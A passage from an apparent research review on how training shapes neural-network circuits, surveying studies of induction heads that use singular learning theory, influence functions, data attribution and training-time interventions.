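Wang and Murfet then tested whether the second pattern identified data that matter for forming the circuit. They picked out the tokens most closely tied to it, many of which complete a repeated sequence, and trained new models in which these tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. Induction heads hardly formed at a weight of zero and formed sooner at weights of two and four. A normal model usually had one induction head, while a model with a weight of four often had three. This is good evidence that repeated sequences caused these heads to form, although it concerns usefulness rather than simplicity.

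### Two rules with the same loss

Wang and Murfet's other experiment comes closer to isolating simplicity. They trained small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were properly nested, but left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. A network could therefore fit the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. The omitted strings reveal which rule a network has learned, because a network that only counts gets them wrong.

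Since both rules reach zero loss, the theory predicts that the one with the lower coefficient will win. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find strings that would raise the coefficient of one rule more than the other, added similar strings to the training data, and trained 100 new networks on each version:

| Training data | Effect on the coefficients | Average accuracy on omitted strings |
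|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 31% |
| Extra strings that are almost nested | Rises for nesting, hardly changes for counting | 0.4% |
| Extra strings with almost equal counts | Falls for both, but more for nesting | 50% |

With the almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count. The other change also moved the networks in the intended direction, but it did so by making nesting simpler, whereas Wang and Murfet had expected it to make counting more complex. They suggest that their method is reliable only for small changes to the data.

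Usefulness could still explain these results. The two rules have equal loss once a network has fully learned them, but the extra strings may have made early steps towards one rule reduce the loss more than early steps towards the other. Wang and Murfet measured the coefficients in finished networks, so their data can't rule this out. Someone could test it by computing the gradients from the extra strings at early checkpoints, before the network has learned either rule.

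### A test on a larger model

Most of the work described so far comes from people connected with Timaeus, a research organisation that specialises in this approach. An outside test, Ji, Wang and Sun's *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, appeared in November 2026. They first used ablation and similar methods to find a circuit for matching brackets in Pythia-1B. The circuit contained 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs. They then compared learning-theory measures with the effects of ablation at all 154 checkpoints.

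In the finished model, the two approaches agreed fairly well about which parts matter for artificial strings of brackets. The correlation between their rankings was 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation dropped to 0.16.

The results for change over training are more discouraging. Ji and colleagues measured how steeply the loss rises around each part's weights. Changes in this steepness had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablating the same part. The correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced each part's own ablation curve with the typical curve for the whole model, so most of the agreement came from a trend that all the parts shared.

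The coefficient itself is closer to a count of the directions in which the weights can't move freely. Changes in this count correlated at 0.47 with changes in ablation effects among the parts outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 among the 26 parts inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a part of the circuit mostly becomes more important by growing stronger in directions that the data already constrain, which doesn't change the count. The coefficient could therefore miss the growth of an established circuit, which is often what researchers most want to date.

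They also divided each change in steepness among the weights responsible for it. Only 21% of the change came from the part's own weights, and the rest from earlier and later parts of the network. A head can therefore appear to become more constrained even when training has hardly changed its weights.

Ji and colleagues also criticise the usual way of estimating the coefficient. In Pythia-1B, the standard settings let each weight move by several times its typical size, which changes the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer describes the region close to the trained weights. If the pull toward the trained weights is strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflects little except the pull. Their own method keeps the samples close to the trained weights, but they have tried it on only one model and one artificial task.

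### Real training is not Bayesian

The free-energy formula describes a learner that weighs all possible parameter settings at once, whereas a real optimiser follows a single path from one random starting point. The formula leaves out the optimiser's step size and the order of its examples, and the optimiser may never come near the region to which a Bayesian learner would give the most probability. It is also unclear what should count as the number of examples partway through a run. If the two kinds of learning lead to different solutions, a circuit's low free energy does not explain why it is in a trained network.

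Wang and Murfet acknowledge the gap, calling the link between the optimiser and the Bayesian learner a hypothesis and not a theorem. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, defend using the theory despite this gap, by deriving predictions as if training were Bayesian and testing them on networks trained in the normal way. Their prediction that an example's influence can change between stages of training held up when they retrained a toy network without particular examples. The bracket experiment also supports this approach, since Wang and Murfet used the theory to predict how ordinary training would turn out.

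This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a source of predictions, but it's less convincing as a defence of the explanation, because the optimiser might favour low coefficients for other reasons, such as weight decay or the noise in its updates. The theory also has an important gap. In its standard examples of a transition, the loss falls and the coefficient rises, but Hoogland and colleagues say that no theory yet fully accounts for the stages in which the coefficient falls.

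### Why simplicity is not a function

Even if the theory describes real training well enough, simplicity can't be a circuit's selected function, because being simple isn't something a circuit *does*. This holds even if simplicity is the whole reason training produced that circuit rather than another. A Bayesian learner favours a simple solution because more weight settings produce it.

Simplicity can explain why a network uses one circuit for a job rather than another that would do it equally well. To identify the job, we still have to ask what lowered the loss. If a circuit forms while the loss falls and the circuit's own coefficient rises, usefulness is the better explanation, because the theory gives no other reason for the added complexity. If the coefficient falls while the loss stays level, simplification is more likely, and this is the pattern to look for in Pythia's grammar circuit.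 If both fall together, we can't tell from these two measurements which explanation is right. In every case, the results of Ji and colleagues are a reason to confirm by ablation that the circuit itself has changed.

The theory is more helpful when two properties always occur together in training. If unfamiliar names always appear in long questions and vice versa, for instance, a circuit that tracks either property reaches the same loss. The bracket networks' training data had the same kind of ambiguity. If the theory is right, the network should tend to learn whichever version is simpler. This could make self-monitoring less likely to develop, because a cue in the wording of a question may well take less machinery to detect than a fact about what the network knows. A researcher could train a separate network to use each cue, estimate both networks' coefficients on the original data, and check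 whether networks trained without this intervention usually learn the cue with the lower coefficient.

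## Tracing a circuit to the training examples that built it

Learning theory may predict which of two equally useful circuits a network will learn, but we have to examine the training data to find out what made a circuit useful. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to some property of the trained network. Researchers have applied it to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences, and have checked the estimates by retraining small models.

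### The influence function

The most direct way to measure an example's contribution is to remove it, retrain the network from scratch and see what changes. Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs. *Under the Influence* (2026) derives the standard method, the influence function, from this leave-one-out comparison. An influence function avoids retraining by using a single trained network to estimate what would happen if one example counted slightly more in training.

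Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the slope for every weight is zero. We now give one example a little extra importance, ε. If g is the gradient of the loss on that example, this adds a slope of εg, and the weights shift until the slope from the rest of the data cancels it. How far they shift depends on the curvature H, which describes how quickly the slopes change as the weights move:

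shift in weights ≈ −ε × H⁻¹g

Let E again measure the effect of interest, with gradient ∇E. Then the change in E per unit of extra importance is

influence of the example on E ≈ −∇E · H⁻¹g

Here g describes how the example pushes on the weights, H⁻¹ converts that push into a change in the weights, and ∇E converts the weight change into a change in the effect.

For a single weight, suppose the example's gradient is −2 and E rises by 3 for each unit increase in the weight. If the curvature is 4, the influence is −3 × ¼ × −2 = 1.5. If the curvature is only 0.5, the influence is 12, because the rest of the data constrain the weight less and the same gradient moves it much further.

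Replacing H⁻¹ with the step size turns the influence formula into the formula for splitting an update by source. But the split describes what an example did in a particular update, while an influence score estimates what would change if the example had more weight. An influence score is therefore not a record of training, even when a researcher computes it at an old checkpoint.

### Approximating the curvature

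H has an entry for every pair of weights, so for a network with 14 million weights it has nearly 200 trillion entries and is too large to invert exactly. It may also have no inverse, because a neural network usually has directions in which its weights can move without changing the loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, so computing H⁻¹ would require dividing by zero. Researchers avoid this by adding a small constant to the curvature, a technique called damping.

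For language models, researchers often approximate the curvature with a method called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and replaces the layer's curvature with two small tables, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs do. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature has a trillion entries and the two tables have a million each. Using the tables alone assumes that the inputs and the gradients are independent, which is often inaccurate, so EK-FAC takes only the directions from the tables and measures the curvature along each one from real gradients.

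In a neural network, an influence score approximates how the trained model would respond to extra weight on a training example. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes two restrictions on that response: the model's parameters must stay close to their present values, and its predictions on other data must change as little as possible. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) points out that the score does not directly predict the result of retraining without the example, because a neural network's loss has no single bowl-shaped minimum.

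The formula also concerns a tiny change to one example. To estimate the effect of removing 100,000 examples, researchers usually add up the individual scores. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) argues that the total hides how differently the members of a group can affect the weights. A high score is therefore a prediction that only an actual training run can test.

### From a prediction to a component

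Most influence studies measure the loss on a test example. In mechanistic data attribution, Chen and colleagues instead measure a probe, a score for how well one component does a particular job. They restrict the gradients and curvature to that component's weights, which greatly reduces the computation and filters out changes elsewhere in the network.

The probe for an induction head uses a block of random tokens, repeated several times. When a token recurs, a working induction head should promote the token that followed it earlier. The probe adds up how much the head's output directly raises the scores of those following tokens. Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict them from the patterns of language it has learned.

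An induction head's query and key weights determine which tokens it attends to, and its value and output weights determine what it copies. Chen and colleagues compute the influence on each of these groups and add the results. They also study the previous-token heads that induction heads rely on. For these heads, the probe is the share of attention that goes to the preceding token, and they compute influence only on the query and key weights.

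### Deleting and duplicating examples

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters from scratch, because the public checkpoints are too far apart to show the heads forming. For each model, they chose the range of steps in which the target head developed and scored every training example in that range. For the smallest model's induction head, the range was steps 1,000 to 1,999, which contained 1,024,000 examples.

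They then reran the training, changing only how it used roughly the top tenth of examples. In some runs they masked those examples to stop them from updating the model, and in others they inserted extra copies. Masking delayed or weakened both kinds of head, and duplication made them form sooner. Masking or duplicating the same number of random examples had little effect.

Random examples are a weak control because the chosen ones might contain more repetition. So for induction heads, the researchers also duplicated examples that matched the chosen ones on features including repeated two- and three-token sequences and document type. The chosen examples still worked best, so the scores evidently reflected something more specific than crude repetition.

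The interventions changed the head's effect on the model's output as well as its attention. On an artificial copying task, ablating the head lowered the correct token's score, and the size of this drop changed over training in the same way as the attention measure.

When the heads formed earlier or later, the improvement in in-context learning shifted the same way. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. It is better evidence than shared timing, but masking repetitive text could also slow other parts of the network that use context. The researchers accept that such hidden causes remain possible.

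### XML, LaTeX and gibberish

The highest-ranked examples for the 14-million-parameter model were full of repetition. They included XML files, LaTeX documents, computer code, database records and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". In text like this, a head that copies whatever followed the current token last time will very often predict the next token correctly.

To test whether the patterns mattered or only these particular documents did, Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the top 2,000 examples and write programs that generate new text with the same structure. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction score at the end of the window in all four models, from 0.43 to 0.49 in the smallest and from 0.51 to 0.56 in the largest. Oddly, patterns from the smallest model's top examples helped the largest model more than patterns from its own, which raised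 its score only to 0.52. The useful property therefore doesn't seem to depend on the details of one network.

Examples that scored highly for one induction head also scored highly for the other induction heads, about ten times as highly as for most non-induction heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, changing the data weakened one induction head by 0.26 while strengthening others, as if they had taken over its function. This evidence therefore helps explain what builds induction heads in general, but much less why a particular head became one.

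For OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues computed influence scores but did not retrain the models, because of the cost. The highest-scoring examples included alphabetical word lists, tables of monthly figures, and repeated phrase templates. Such text plausibly helped build the heads, but without retraining, the scores remain untested predictions.

### Speed more than existence

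Influence was very uneven. Among the examples with positive scores, the top 10% accounted for up to half of the total. However, three other results are evidence against the idea that a small set of special documents created the heads.

When Chen and colleagues masked a random 95% of the examples in the window, the induction score still rose noticeably. High-scoring examples were spread evenly through the period the researchers studied, and were interchangeable. In steps 1,400 to 1,500 of the smallest model's training, high-scoring examples from earlier or later steps also worked, and all of them worked better than random replacements. The models with masked or duplicated examples eventually reached similar induction scores.

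Chen and colleagues infer that the push towards induction builds up steadily until the heads appear. Suppose a head forms once it has received 1,000 units of push, and ordinary text supplies one unit per step, so the head forms at step 1,000. If the top tenth of examples supply half the push, removing them leaves half a unit per step and delays the head until step 2,000. The head still forms because the remaining text contains plenty of repetition.

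Real training is more complicated than this calculation, by which a twentieth of the gradient should take twenty times as long to build the circuit. That makes the 95% result look surprising. Pythia's optimiser, Adam, may partly explain it, because Adam rescales updates when gradients become smaller.

The chosen examples therefore affected how fast the heads formed more than whether they formed. This result covers only the top tenth of examples within a limited window, so it doesn't show the same for repetition as a whole. When Wang and Murfet gave zero weight throughout training to the tokens most closely tied to induction, the heads hardly formed. The two results are consistent if repeated sequences were necessary but no particular batch of them was. A history of selection for an induction head should therefore name a kind of text. A list of influential documents is evidence about that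 kind, but most of the documents on it were replaceable.

### Influence that changes sign

Lee and colleagues argue that when a network learns in stages, a training example's effect can depend on when in training it is used. The standard influence function misses this because it gives each example a single score. They instead compute influence separately at many checkpoints, a method they call stagewise attribution.

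Bayesian influence functions avoid inverting the Hessian by sampling nearby weights, as susceptibilities do, but they compare the losses on two individual examples. If the losses tend to rise and fall together across the samples, giving one example more weight in training should lower the loss on the other, and if they tend to move in opposite directions, it should raise it. This works at any checkpoint, including one from before the network has seen the example being weighted.

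Learning theory gives a reason to expect sudden changes. Suppose a Bayesian learner is moving from one region of weights to another, and the two regions differ in their loss on both examples. The move itself then makes the two losses vary together, and contributes an amount equal to

share in old region × share in new region × difference in first loss × difference in second loss

If the loss differences are 2 and 1, the contribution is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5 when the learner is split evenly between the two regions, but 0.18 when the split is 90 to 10. Influence can therefore peak in the middle of a transition. It can also change sign if the two examples push the learner in the same direction in one region and in opposite directions in the other.

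Lee and colleagues tested this on a small network that learned the features of eight living things. It first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then one mammal from another. Early on, training on the dog improved the network's predictions about the sparrow, because both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog made those predictions worse.

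Retraining the network without the dog gave a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues had chosen the sampling settings that best matched the retraining results, which makes the agreement look stronger than it is. But a separate calculation based on the network's equations also gave the same pattern.

They then removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data at a time. Removing it around pass 3,000 harmed the network's learning about the cat the most, while removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. The influence estimates had their lowest and highest points at these times. The same example therefore helped and hurt learning about cats at different times, and a single score could describe at most one of these effects.

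Language models showed similar changes. In Pythia-14M, the influence between tokens that complete repeated sequences began to strengthen around step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then declined. Very early in training, learning to predict opening delimiters, such as opening brackets, helped the model predict closing ones, and vice versa, but the two soon began to interfere with each other.

The best evidence that timing matters for a circuit comes from a model with 3 million parameters. Lee and colleagues made induction tokens count four times as much during a 500-step window, and varied when the window came. All the runs had the same starting weights and data order. Without the extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed them or stopped stable heads from forming, extra weight from step 2,000 to 2,500 made little difference, and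 extra weight after step 4,000 made them form as early as step 5,000. Lee and colleagues seem to have done only one run for each timing, so the exact steps may not mean much, but the shift from delaying the heads to speeding them up is large.

This is consistent with the finding that high-scoring examples from any part of the window were interchangeable, because Chen and colleagues varied where the examples came from, while Lee and colleagues varied when the network trained on them.

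### Why a final score can misstate history

Suppose a training example has an influence of +3 on a circuit while the circuit is forming and −1 at the end of training. A researcher who has only the final model would conclude that the example weakens the circuit, although it helped to build it.

Adding up influence across checkpoints only partly solves the problem. If an example's influence is +3 during formation and −3 later, the total is zero, and the example looks irrelevant. Lee and colleagues raise this worry about methods that add up an example's contributions over a whole training run. The total may be the right measure of how much an example mattered overall, but identifying selected function requires separate scores for formation and persistence.

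In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of score. They ranked training sequences by their influence on two attention heads that match repeated content in a model with 350 million parameters. They did this at 1.5 billion tokens, when the matching was forming, and again at 3 billion. They selected 585,728 sequences from each ranking, and the two selections shared only 280,560, or 48%.

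They then trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters on each selection. At 1.2 billion tokens, the loss was 3.796 with the earlier selection and 3.822 with the later one, and the matching ability was also better developed with the earlier one. The difference is small, and each selection had only one run. But in a separate check of how useful each selection's updates were, the earlier selection was ahead until 0.6 billion tokens and behind after that, as one would expect if different examples matter at different stages.

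Their larger model also illustrates a problem with restricting the score to one component. The heads that ranked highest at 0.3 billion tokens had all dropped out of the top eight by the end of training. Someone who scored examples for the weights of the final model's best heads would be investigating heads that contributed little when the ability first appeared.

### The researcher chooses the probe

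An influence score always measures influence on an effect that someone chose in advance. Chen and colleagues show that this choice matters even for a well-understood component, the induction head. When their probe measured only where the head attends, and not what it copies, the highest-scoring examples were less effective at building the head.

The problem is more serious for a circuit with several effects. In the invented network that declines questions about unfamiliar names, the politeness of the refusals was only a by-product. Yet a probe for politeness would rank the training examples in the same order as a probe for declining, because both effects grow with the same weight. The method would find the examples that "built" the politeness without revealing that politeness played no part in why the link formed.

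The gates in Gemma3-27B, which make the model more likely to say "No", raise the same difficulty. A researcher could use a probe for predicting "no" in ordinary text or one for denying injected thoughts, and each would produce a list of influential examples. Comparing the scores wouldn't show which effect mattered, because the two probes measure different things in different units.

A probe also requires the researcher to know which component to look at. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) try to remove this requirement when studying refusals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They fit a simple equation that uses 75 internal features to predict how strongly the model tends to refuse, then estimate how a single update on each of 200 training pairs would change the equation. Individual pairs routinely affected several features, and some had their largest effect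 on a feature they were not meant to change.

This is a useful warning that an example can do more than its author intended, but it depends on choosing an equation instead of a circuit. The equation was also not very accurate. On one set of harmful prompts, its predictions of whether the model would refuse were right 67.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. The scaling of the scores can also change which examples appear to matter. Habibi and colleagues found that dividing each score by the size of the example's gradient reversed the order they expected between harmful and harmless pairs, so they left that step out. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* includes a similar correction, and neither choice is obviously wrong.

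### Strengthening a circuit and benefiting from it

Even with the right probe, a high score does not show that the circuit helped on the example, because the gradient g also reflects effects that the probe doesn't measure. Suppose a change to a head's weights lowers the loss on a legal document only because the head tracks section numbers better. If the same change also makes the head better at copying repeated phrases, the document gets a high score for copying, even though copying did not help on that document.

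The joint test therefore adds an ablation to the attribution, but on natural text Chen and colleagues did only the attribution. They ablated the head on artificial sequences, which shows that it can copy, but not where copying reduced the training loss. To complete the test, they would need to ablate the head at a checkpoint in the middle of the window and measure how much the loss rises on new XML and LaTeX and on ordinary prose. An induction head would very probably pass, since copying obviously helps with repetitive text. It is much less obvious which examples a self-monitoring circuit would help with.

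The experiments also cover only how the circuit formed. In the 14-million-parameter model, the induction score began to fluctuate after step 2,000, and Chen and colleagues left that period out because they wanted to know how the circuit originated. That is reasonable given the computation required, but their scores provide no evidence about why the heads were still there at the end of training, which determines their function on the modern-history view. Finding out would require recomputing the scores and repeating the ablations late in training.

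### Influence through earlier components

A score restricted to one head's weights also leaves out the text's effects on the rest of the network. Some text might not affect an induction head directly, but might enable it to work by strengthening the previous-token head it relies on. The induction head's score leaves out this contribution. Chen and colleagues concede this and describe their scores as a first approximation.

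Chen and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of adding up an example's influence on every component along the path, because the sum would mix two different histories. An example may strengthen a previous-token head because attending to the previous token is useful in itself, or only because an induction head further along uses the result. The previous-token head's own score is not enough to distinguish these cases.

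Some evidence suggests that the second kind of influence is substantial. When Wang and Murfet set the weight of induction tokens to zero, previous-token heads developed poorly as well. Much of the pressure on previous-token heads may therefore have come from the usefulness of the later induction heads, although the induction tokens could also have trained the previous-token heads in some other way.

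This limit matters more for the circuit in Gemma3-27B than for induction heads, because the Gemma circuit's gates depend on evidence carriers that are mostly in earlier layers. If a researcher scored training examples only by their influence on the gates' weights, a geology textbook could score near zero even if training on it had built the carrier for geological terms that helps the model detect an injected thought about granite.

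## Changing the training run to test a cause

Researchers can use checkpoints and influence scores to develop a hypothesis about why a circuit formed, but to test it they have to change something and train again. They can delete or duplicate influential examples, change the architecture, hold part of the network's activity fixed while the rest learns, add a term to the loss, or put the same data in a different order.

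Observing a training run can't rule out that two changes in a model share a cause. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) suggest in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that a model could gain both induction heads and in-context learning by learning to make its layers work together. If changing the training run makes the heads form earlier and in-context learning also appears earlier, a common cause becomes less plausible.

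To say that training selected a circuit for an effect is to make two claims, which need different interventions to test. The first is that the circuit's effect lowered the loss, which researchers can test by helping or blocking the circuit. The second is that the circuit formed because its effect lowered the loss, which they can test by changing what lowers the loss. The three experiments that founded this method mostly concern the first claim.

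### A one-layer model with altered keys

An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and attends to the tokens whose keys match. In the sequence A B … A, an induction head at the second A has to attend to B, but the key for B carries no information about A until a previous-token head in an earlier layer has supplied it. A one-layer model therefore can't form induction heads.

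Olsson and colleagues removed the obstacle by letting each head blend the keys of neighbouring tokens:

new key for token j = s × key for token j + (1 − s) × key for token j − 1

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. When s is 1, the head works as usual. When s is near 0, the key for B is almost the same as the key for A, so a query for A matches B.

Ordinary one-layer models never develop much in-context learning. With the altered keys, one-layer models did develop it, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than usual. The one-layer result also counts against the common cause, because a one-layer model has no second layer to combine with the first.

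Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as weak for large models, where other mechanisms may contribute. The altered keys also make it easier for a head to use any pattern involving two neighbouring tokens, not just induction. The training data stayed the same, so the result does not show which kinds of text favoured the heads.

### Clamping activity throughout training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied why induction heads appear so suddenly. They trained a small network with two layers of eight attention heads. Each training sequence shows two handwritten characters with their labels, then repeats one, and the network has to give its label. The labels change at random between sequences, so memorising them is useless. For a long time, only half the network's answers are right, because it picks one of the two labels it has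 seen. Then accuracy climbs quickly to 99.99% as the induction heads form.

To find out what delayed the sudden change, the researchers used a method they call clamping, in which they overwrote some of the network's activity with ideal values at every training step and let the rest learn normally. When they supplied perfect attention to the previous token, the change was about as sudden as before. When they supplied everything the first layer has to do, the change took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything except the copying of the label, the network gradually learned to copy, with no sudden change.

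From these and similar runs they identified three subcircuits:

- one that passes information about each token to the next position
- one that matches the repeated character to its first appearance
- one that copies the label to the output

They think the change is sudden because the three subcircuits interact, and a simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the subcircuits have strengths a, b and c, each starting at 0.1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². The slope of the loss with respect to a is −(1 − abc) × bc, or about −0.01. Clamping b and c at 1 makes the slope −0.9, about 90 times as steep. Each subcircuit therefore receives very little training pressure until the others work, so an account of why training selected one of them has to mention the others.

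A study of checkpoints would have missed part of how copying develops. Singh and colleagues also took checkpoints from an ordinary run, supplied perfect matching at each one, and measured how well the network could copy. Copying seemed to appear suddenly in this test, but it developed smoothly in the clamped run, where the other subcircuits were in place from the start.

Clamping also helped explain the effect of the data. Adding more characters slowed only matching, and adding more labels slowed only copying. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) later analyzed the timing mathematically in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They proved that training a simplified transformer stays within 19 dimensions of the space of weights, and in experiments only three of these accounted for the emergence of an induction head. The time until the head emerged grew with the square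 of the context length, so doubling the context would roughly quadruple it.

### Suppressing attention to syntax

BERT is a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of its heads attend from a word to its grammatical neighbours, for example from a noun to the adjective that describes it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) that this syntactic attention appears abruptly during training, shortly before the model gets better at difficult grammar.

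Because ablating a finished model can't show whether it needed the attention in order to learn the grammar, they intervened during training, with an extra term in the loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × attention to grammatical neighbours

A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. They trained three models with different random seeds for each setting. These are the averages after 100,000 steps:

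| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | General language tasks | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues' results support the claim that syntactic attention helps grammatical ability, since both the loss and the grammar score got worse without it. Rewarding it, however, left grammar unchanged and damaged everything else. Their conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability seems too strong. The models had to pick which of two sentences was acceptable, so guessing scores 0.5. Normal models scored 0.24 above that, and the penalised models still scored about 0.17 above it. Chen and colleagues also accept that the models eventually find other ways to represent some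 of what they lost.

The effect also depended on timing. Briefly penalising the attention made the models slightly better, though this advantage faded with longer training. Under the penalty, the loss dropped early, around step 6,000, apparently because the models had learned an alternative strategy. Lifting the penalty during that drop produced the worst models, and after a long enough penalty the usual surge in syntactic attention did not occur.

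The penalty may also have disturbed more than syntax, because it discouraged all attention to a word's grammatical neighbours, which are useful for guessing its meaning too. A control run that penalises attention to the same number of nearby but grammatically unrelated words would show how much of the damage was specific to losing the grammatical neighbours.

### Taking away the reason to copy

More recent work changes the selection pressure and observes what happens to the circuit. Wang and Murfet gave induction tokens zero weight in a 3-million-parameter model. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 1-billion-parameter models. They trained one model normally and another, called Hapax, with a loss that skipped every token an induction head could predict, that is, any token that completes a pair already seen in the text.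 This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

By the end of training, Hapax was 66% less accurate than the normal model at continuing repeated random sequences. At some point in training, 12 of the 128 heads in the normal model passed a strict test for the induction attention pattern, compared with one head in Hapax.

Skipping almost a third of the tokens might weaken any circuit, so Şahin and colleagues trained a control model that skipped the same number at random. After 5,000 steps, this model continued random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for Hapax. This is very good evidence that training a model to predict repeated pairs builds strong induction heads.

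However, Hapax penalised copying as well as removing the reward for it. Its loss skips every token that copying the earlier continuation would predict correctly, so copying gives the wrong answer on every token the loss counts. The model's behaviour fits this. It became *less* likely to repeat natural text as training went on, and 6 of its 10 most induction-like heads lowered the probability of the repeated token, compared with 2 of 10 in the normal model. A version that only removed the reward would also have to skip the tokens where copying fails.

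Some of the attention pattern still remained, and part of it may come from the random starting weights. When Şahin and colleagues copied previous-token information from a trained model into an untrained one, the highest score for induction-like attention rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Two of the heads whose scores rose were among Hapax's three strongest at the end of training.

The experiment also suggests that Olsson and colleagues' altered keys mostly shifted copying rather than in-context learning in general. Hapax could still learn from examples when it could not copy the answer, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing other countries paired with theirs. Across 34 such tasks it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the examples never contained the right answer, Hapax did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%. And when Şahin and colleagues calculated the usual in-context learning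 score only on tokens that copying cannot predict, the normal model's sudden improvement disappeared.

In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) reduced the need for induction heads without changing the training data. They gave models an extra output component that can point to an earlier token and copy it directly. On a short test sequence, their 1.7-billion-parameter models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, even though their models copied better. We would expect this if training builds induction heads for copying, because a model that can already copy gains less from them. But the new component also gives gradients another route into the network, and Godey and Artzi attribute most of its benefits to that, so the two kinds of model differ in more than how much they need induction heads for copying.

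### Changing only the order

In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen and colleagues tested whether the order of the data matters when its content stays the same. They trained two models of about 1.5 billion parameters from the same starting weights on the same 100 billion tokens. One model saw the tokens in an ordinary order. The other began with 1.2 billion tokens that the researchers had chosen for their influence on an induction-like circuit. The early examples exercised both of the circuit's first two steps (linking neighbouring tokens and matching repeated content), and the later ones exercised only matching.

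Matching developed earlier in the second model. Its final perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 12.50, compared with 12.56 for the model trained in the ordinary order. It had reached 12.56 after 82 billion tokens. An early advantage that lasts this long is striking, but there was only one run of each kind.

The evidence that the *order* of the two steps matters is weaker. In a 160-million-parameter model, the chosen order gave a perplexity 0.2% lower than mixing the same examples together and 0.4% lower than reversing them, again with one run each. On web text, the reversed order was best. Repeating a related comparison from three different starting points gave benefits ranging from 1.0% to 1.6%, and that spread of 0.6 percentage points is larger than either of these differences.

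The order in which a model learns two tasks may also affect how separate their circuits are. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Bruijns and colleagues in which models trained on one task before the other formed separable circuits for the two. This made it easier to train the models later to refuse only one of the tasks.

### Substitutes, seeds and cost

If researchers block a circuit and the network learns the task anyway, the circuit may still have been selected for that task. Singh and colleagues trained their network with only one of its eight second-layer heads switched on, and repeated this for each head. Each head learned the task alone, but later than the full network did. Blocking just the strongest head would have barely changed final accuracy. As with deleted examples, the delay in learning is more informative than the final result, and it helps to check whether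 other heads become stronger when one is blocked.

Substitute pathways can also mislead tests on finished networks. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), switching off four features linked to an unwanted behaviour left the behaviour's rate at 88%, apparently because other pathways compensated. Holding the features at zero during further training brought the rate down to 0%, though the two cases also differ in whether the network was trained further.

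Clamping weights can also give results that depend on the random seed. Singh and colleagues first tried to clamp the first layer by using finished weights from another run. The second layer learned much faster when those weights came from a run with the same seed, because runs with different seeds store the same information in different directions. They therefore clamped activity instead, but making all the first-layer heads attend to the previous token slowed learning severely, perhaps because some of them normally help with copying.

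Repeating runs makes chance a much less likely explanation for a difference between conditions. Suppose a circuit forms in every run under the first condition and in none under the second. If the condition made no difference, and the circuit formed in exactly half the runs, the chance of this split would be 1 in 2 with one run per condition, 1 in 20 with three, and 1 in 252 with five.

Researchers can also start both versions from the same checkpoint, which Barez and colleagues call a forked run. Early forks need many repeats, because even a different order of examples can lead two copies to quite different solutions at that stage. Later forks are more stable, but the circuit may already exist by then.

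The main obstacle is the computing power required. One of Singh and colleagues' runs took seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, but Godey and Artzi's 1.7-billion-parameter runs took about 900 hours each on a modern AI chip. Godey and Artzi therefore tested the effect of seeds on 135-million-parameter models, which took about 50 hours each to train. The improvement in loss in these smaller models was at least 15 times the typical variation between seeds, but this doesn't tell us how much the number of induction heads varies between seeds in the larger models. Şahin and colleagues stopped their random control at 5,000 of 19,900 steps because they lacked the computing power to continue.

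Small models can stand in for large ones when both develop the same circuit. Chen and colleagues used a 350-million-parameter model to choose the training data for a larger one, and matching still formed earlier in the larger model. This approach is less promising for self-monitoring, because small models may not develop the circuit at all. The best-mapped self-monitoring circuit is in a model with 27 billion parameters, and in Llama-3.1-8B the apparent detection of injected thoughts was only a general shift towards answering "yes".

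### Matched models for a self-monitor

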